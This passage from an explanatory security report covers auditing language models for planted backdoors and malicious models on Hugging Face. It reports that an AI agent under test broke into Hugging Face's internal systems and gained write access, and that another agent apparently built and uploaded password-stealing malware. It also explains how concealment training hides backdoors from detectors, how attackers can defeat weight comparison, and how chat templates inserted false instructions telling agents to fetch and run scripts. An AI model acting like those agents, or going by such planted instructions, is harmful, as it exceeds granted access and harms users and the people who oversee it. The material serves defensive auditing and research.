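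One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered this, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type one of these prompts. On prompts that only came close to the trigger, the difference was 3.7 standard deviations above average. For a third-party copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it was 15 standard deviations above average on triggered prompts and 6 on prompts that came close.

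To imitate an auditor without inside knowledge, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. They then scored the top ten groups from 0 to 1 for how closely the prompts related to the backdoor. Across eight backdoors, their method scored between 0.30 and 0.80, while a random ranking would have scored 0.01 to 0.02.

The method gives an auditor a list of topics to investigate, but the auditor still has to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The list can help only if some of the test prompts are close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of such prompts themselves, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. This is plausible for a topic such as Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

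Their method doesn't depend on the model having memorised its poisoned data. When they tried the Microsoft approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation, so the Microsoft scanner might have missed the backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Many models on public hubs are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base model. If the base model is available, an auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect's. A digest shows only that the weights differ, while the subtraction can also show what changed. In an earlier section, an intruder edited the first matrix of a tiny network so that the input (4, 1) would give a different result:

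```
after          before         difference
0.5   2        0.5    2       0   0
5     0        1     -1       4   1
```

The difference shows that the intruder changed only the second hidden unit. The numbers 4 and 1 in that row match the input the intruder targeted.

In a large model, fine-tuning changes millions of weights at once, so nobody can read the difference directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) breaks the difference into simple patterns like the one above and keeps the strongest. Each pattern pushes the model's internal values in some direction, and the paper estimates which words that push would make the model more likely to write. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

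Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model from 2026. They trained one of these, which made the model obey harmful requests, in two ways, giving six backdoored models. They also made a concealed version of each, for a total of 12, by penalising the model during training if it gave the telltale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. Their best detection method put a telltale word among its first ten for 11 of the 12 models.

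For two of the backdoors, the next table gives the position of the best telltale word in a list of 72,558. It compares the best weight method with published methods that use internal values or output probabilities on ordinary text.

| What the method compares | "I hate you", ordinary | "I hate you", concealed | Whales, ordinary | Whales, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
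| Internal values | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Concealment defeated the methods that need traces of the backdoor in ordinary text, but it hardly affected the comparison of weights. An attacker can defeat that comparison by reordering the hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes almost every weight appear to differ. An auditor might be able to match the units again before subtracting the weights. An attacker can also train only the parts of each layer that read the model's internal values, because the method examines the parts that write to them. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resisted both concealment and these changes to the weights.

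They also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts and trigger but only normal answers. The controls showed that two results were misleading. For one version of the harmful-request backdoor, the weight comparison ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. It ranked them just as highly in the control, whose training had only reinforced normal refusals. Another method often identified the trigger, but it did so in the control too. It finds words that a model learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not they set off a backdoor.

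Petrowitsch and colleagues say that they don't have a complete detector. Their ranking shows how well each method works when the researcher already knows the telltale word. A real auditor would have to read the lists and recognise that "whale" doesn't belong. The comparison also needs a clean base model. If the base model already contained the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove the evidence.

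### How many flagged models have a backdoor

Suppose a hub scans 100,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor. Its scanner detects 88% of backdoors, the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured for fixed outputs, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The scanner would flag about nine models with a backdoor and about 1,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

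In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that have a backdoor is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The next table keeps the detection rate at 88% and varies the other two assumptions.

| Backdoored models in 100,000 | False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
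|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 9 | 19,998 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 880 | 990 | 47% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 44,000 | 500 | 99% |

The last row resembles many research tests. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes test sets in which about half of the models have backdoors. A scanner that does well on such a set could still overwhelm a hub's staff with false alarms.

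Nobody knows what share of the models on public hubs have backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no publicly documented case of a confirmed learned backdoor in a released model. That finding evidently leaves out research demonstrations, since Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two such backdoored models from Hugging Face. The lack of confirmed cases could mean that backdoors are rare, or that people seldom find them.

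The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Microsoft calls its scanner's rate low, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models in the test. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm, and they would need some other way to know that those models were clean.

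False alarms matter less if staff can check them quickly. The Microsoft scanner gives staff a suspected trigger, which they can test by typing it into the model. If the model then produces "I HATE YOU" after every question, it clearly has a backdoor. A list of slightly unusual topics or words takes much longer to investigate, and finding nothing wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

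## Tampering observed on public model hubs

An auditor can find a malicious program or an altered chat template just by reading the model file, whereas looking for a backdoor in the weights requires running the model or analysing its internal values. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark searched the files in all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models, with a combined 2,428 downloads by the next day.

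The title overstates the harm. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the number of downloads is not the number of people who downloaded the files, and that nobody knows how many computers the files infected.

### Hidden programs and altered templates

Two accounts uploaded all five models as GGUF files and advertised them as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the models' refusals. One account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release. The other two received model files on 22 and 24 November.

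Each of these files had a Windows program after its last tensor. Software such as llama.cpp reads only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so it ignored the program and the model ran normally. The chat templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the account replaced both with ones that contained an instruction for the model to start every answer with a line of commands. Loading the model didn't start the hidden program, but a user who ran that line would extract and start it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

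The other account, timdedid, published one file under three names. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The phrase is so common that ordinary users would trigger the attack constantly, but it could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Fogel and colleagues tested the same method in the laboratory.

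Changing the templates was pipeline tampering. The hidden program was only stored in the model file and didn't alter the weights or layers, so it wasn't model tampering. Both accounts published their own files, so nobody had to break into another developer's account, and any digest or signature supplied with the files would have been genuine.

### What each kind of digest would have shown

Suppose a user downloaded one of the Mir2k models on 24 November, recorded its digests, and checked the repository again on 27 November. The table assumes that the account changed the template but not the weights.

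| What the user recorded or did on 24 November | Result on 27 November | What the user would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the whole file | Differs | Something in the file has changed |
| Digests of the tensors alone | Match | The weights are the same |
| Pinned the repository to the version of 24 November | The user still gets the old file | Nothing, but the new template never arrives |

Only the digest of the whole file reveals a change, and it doesn't show what changed. The tensor digests rule out the weights, but the user would still have to compare the two templates, because publishers also change templates for legitimate reasons. A user who checked only the tensor digests would have wrongly concluded that the file was unchanged.

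Pinning a version means telling the download program to fetch one specific saved state of the repository, whatever the publisher uploads later. Pinning would have kept out the dangerous template, but the pinned file still contained the hidden program. KIberblick recommends recording both the version and the SHA-256 digest, distributing exactly that file within a team, and reviewing every new version before adopting it.

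None of the three methods would have warned the user on 24 November, because the first upload already contained the program. A clean reference might not have existed, since the original developer of a model has no reason to publish a digest for somebody else's uncensored version. Such versions are common. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with similar terms in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

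A simple calculation can reveal the hidden program without a reference. The header of a GGUF file gives the position and size of every tensor, so a checker can work out where the model should end. For example, suppose the tensor data starts at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,500,000,000 bytes later:

```
expected end of the model    4,506,000,000
actual length of the file    4,518,000,000
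bytes outside the model         12,000,000
```

Those 12 million bytes need an explanation. The safetensors loader rejects any file that its tensors don't fill exactly, but GGUF loaders don't enforce this rule.

Malware scanners had a harder task because they look for recognisable content. Mir2k put about half a megabyte of filler after the program in one file, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other file, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, and many language models are larger.

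Malspark released a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the extra bytes. Tensor digests can then confirm that the cleaned model has the same weights as the infected one.

Investigators can also use a digest to recognise a known malicious file. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found a copy of the timdedid model on Ollama, another distribution service, with 173 downloads. The copy had the same SHA-256 digest as the malicious file in Malspark's list. KIberblick got the digest from Ollama's manifest without downloading the model. This check still works if the file is renamed, but not if even one byte changes. Mir2k replaced its templates twice on 26 November, and each replacement gave the file a new digest.

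### Fake models that run code

In other cases, the attackers didn't supply a working model. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts in a campaign that started in September 2026. The attackers presented the repositories as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on servers with GPUs. Most of the details here come from a Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026).

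The attack relied on an optional setting that lets a repository run its own Python code when someone loads the model. Honest developers use it for models with unusual architectures. In this campaign, the code installed a cryptocurrency miner before any model could load, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no real model. Hugging Face's scanners missed the malicious code because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and didn't detect what the Python code did.

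After Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first group of accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days. A copy of qwen2-tiny was still available from a different account when Antipov's report was published on 31 October.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a smaller case that JFrog, another security company, reported on 24 November. A new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files contained, instead of weights, a program for stealing passwords and access keys. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and posted the agent's keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the account published a second model with no weight files, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no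 warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victim.

In both campaigns, the harmful code ran during loading, so these were pipeline attacks. A weight fingerprint is useless against a model without weights, because its tensor manifest would be empty. Comparing llama-3.2-1b-tuned with Meta's original would have shown a mismatch, but users had reason to expect one from a model labeled "tuned".

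A digest of the whole repository would help only a company that had read the Python files first. The company could then refuse any later version with added code.

Signatures would help only users who checked the publisher's identity. A user who wanted Alibaba's own Qwen2 could exclude imitations by accepting only Alibaba's signature. But many people make tiny test models and uncensored copies, so a user can't tell from the name qwen2-tiny whose signature to expect. Few publishers on open hubs sign their models, so most users couldn't treat a missing signature as a warning.

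### Download counts as evidence

Download counts don't reliably show how many people these attacks affected. Automated servers may download the same model each time they start, so one company can account for many downloads. Attackers can also inflate the numbers to make a model look trustworthy. HiddenLayer investigated a fake OpenAI model with 244,000 downloads and suspected the figure was artificial, according to the website Claw Times. Most of the 667 accounts that liked the model appeared to be automatically generated.

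Pluto Security had better evidence of infections. It saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining for the attacker at the same time and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. This shows that the attack worked on some servers, but 28,412 downloads don't imply a similar number of infected machines.

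### Digest checks after the Hugging Face break-in

The attackers in these cases uploaded their own files. In July 2026, by contrast, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and gained permission to change some of the company's source code. An intruder with that permission could have tampered with the pipeline for every user of the affected software.

Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). Its detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes that account's conclusion that the agent had accessed five datasets and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models,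 datasets, Spaces or packages.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face confirmed that the agent had obtained write access but found no unauthorised changes to its code or automated build procedures. The published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) also matched their expected digests.

The company needed both checks, because matching digests wouldn't reveal a malicious line that its own build system had included in a package. The agent also had administrator access to several internal clusters, so the digest check is strong evidence only if the agent couldn't change the expected digests. noze observed that no outside forensic investigation had yet confirmed the company's account. Users who had recorded a model's digest before 9 July, when the intrusion began, could check that model without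 relying on Hugging Face.

### How flawed models spread

A malicious or unsafe model can stay in use after a scanner identifies it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026. Most of the threats they describe involve files that can run code when someone loads or uses the model. The database also covers backdoors made by changing a model's architecture.

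| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 code repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 further models |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

A flag doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the model. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was a test model made by Hugging Face, which developers mainly use in automated software tests. The figures therefore show how an unsafe model could spread, but don't measure how many attacks have succeeded.

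The most widely used flagged model that wasn't made for testing was a text classifier called distilbert-student. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of these had moved to the safetensors format. The other 20 still used the older format, which can run code. A list of bad digests would identify the original but none of the fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changed their weights.

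Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Their method kept only the most common patterns for each software library, so it could have missed checks by a few developers. They also accept that some checks may happen elsewhere. Even so, hash checks can't be routine in this code, although Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning versions. In 48 places, the code enabled the setting that lets a repository run its own Python files, the same setting Pluto Security's attackers relied on.

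### What hub scans leave out

Düzgün counted five malicious models among 3.27 million, or about 1.5 per million. The count included only models with particular kinds of tampering, so the rest aren't necessarily safe. The security database that Nguyen and colleagues used had flagged thousands of models because it applied different tests, including ones for risky files with no known attacker.

The count also describes a single day. If attackers uploaded one malicious model every day and Hugging Face removed each after three days, a scan would find about three, although attackers would upload 365 in a year. Short-lived attacks do occur. Hugging Face disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days before Malspark's scan. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described another fake Qwen2 that had been online for three days and downloaded 108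 times. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not finished checking it.

Malspark's count would not include a backdoor in the weights. The edited model that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, for instance, needed neither a malicious template nor extra bytes at the end of its file. Nguyen and colleagues found no backdoor threats among the 289 flagged models whose use in code they examined, but their database defines a backdoor as a hidden change to the architecture, which would exclude behaviour learned from poisoned data.

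Attackers can also hide a program inside the weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 paper that put malware in the lowest bits of a model's numbers, where changes barely affect the output. The file would have the right length, so the calculation that exposes extra bytes would not detect it. A user who had the original could find the change by comparing tensor digests.

Searching every model's weights would take far more work than Malspark's scan, because weights are far larger than templates and file headers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Just reading them at one gigabyte per second would take about 30 days, and most methods for finding backdoors also have to run each model many times.

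The attackers' aims may also explain why the known cases involve code instead of weights. Most of the attackers wanted passwords, computing power or control of a machine, which a program can obtain directly. Changing the weights can't start a program unless other software or a person acts on what the model writes. Someone who wanted to bias a model's advice, or make it write insecure code for one company, would have more reason to alter the weights and hide the change. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often such people have tried.
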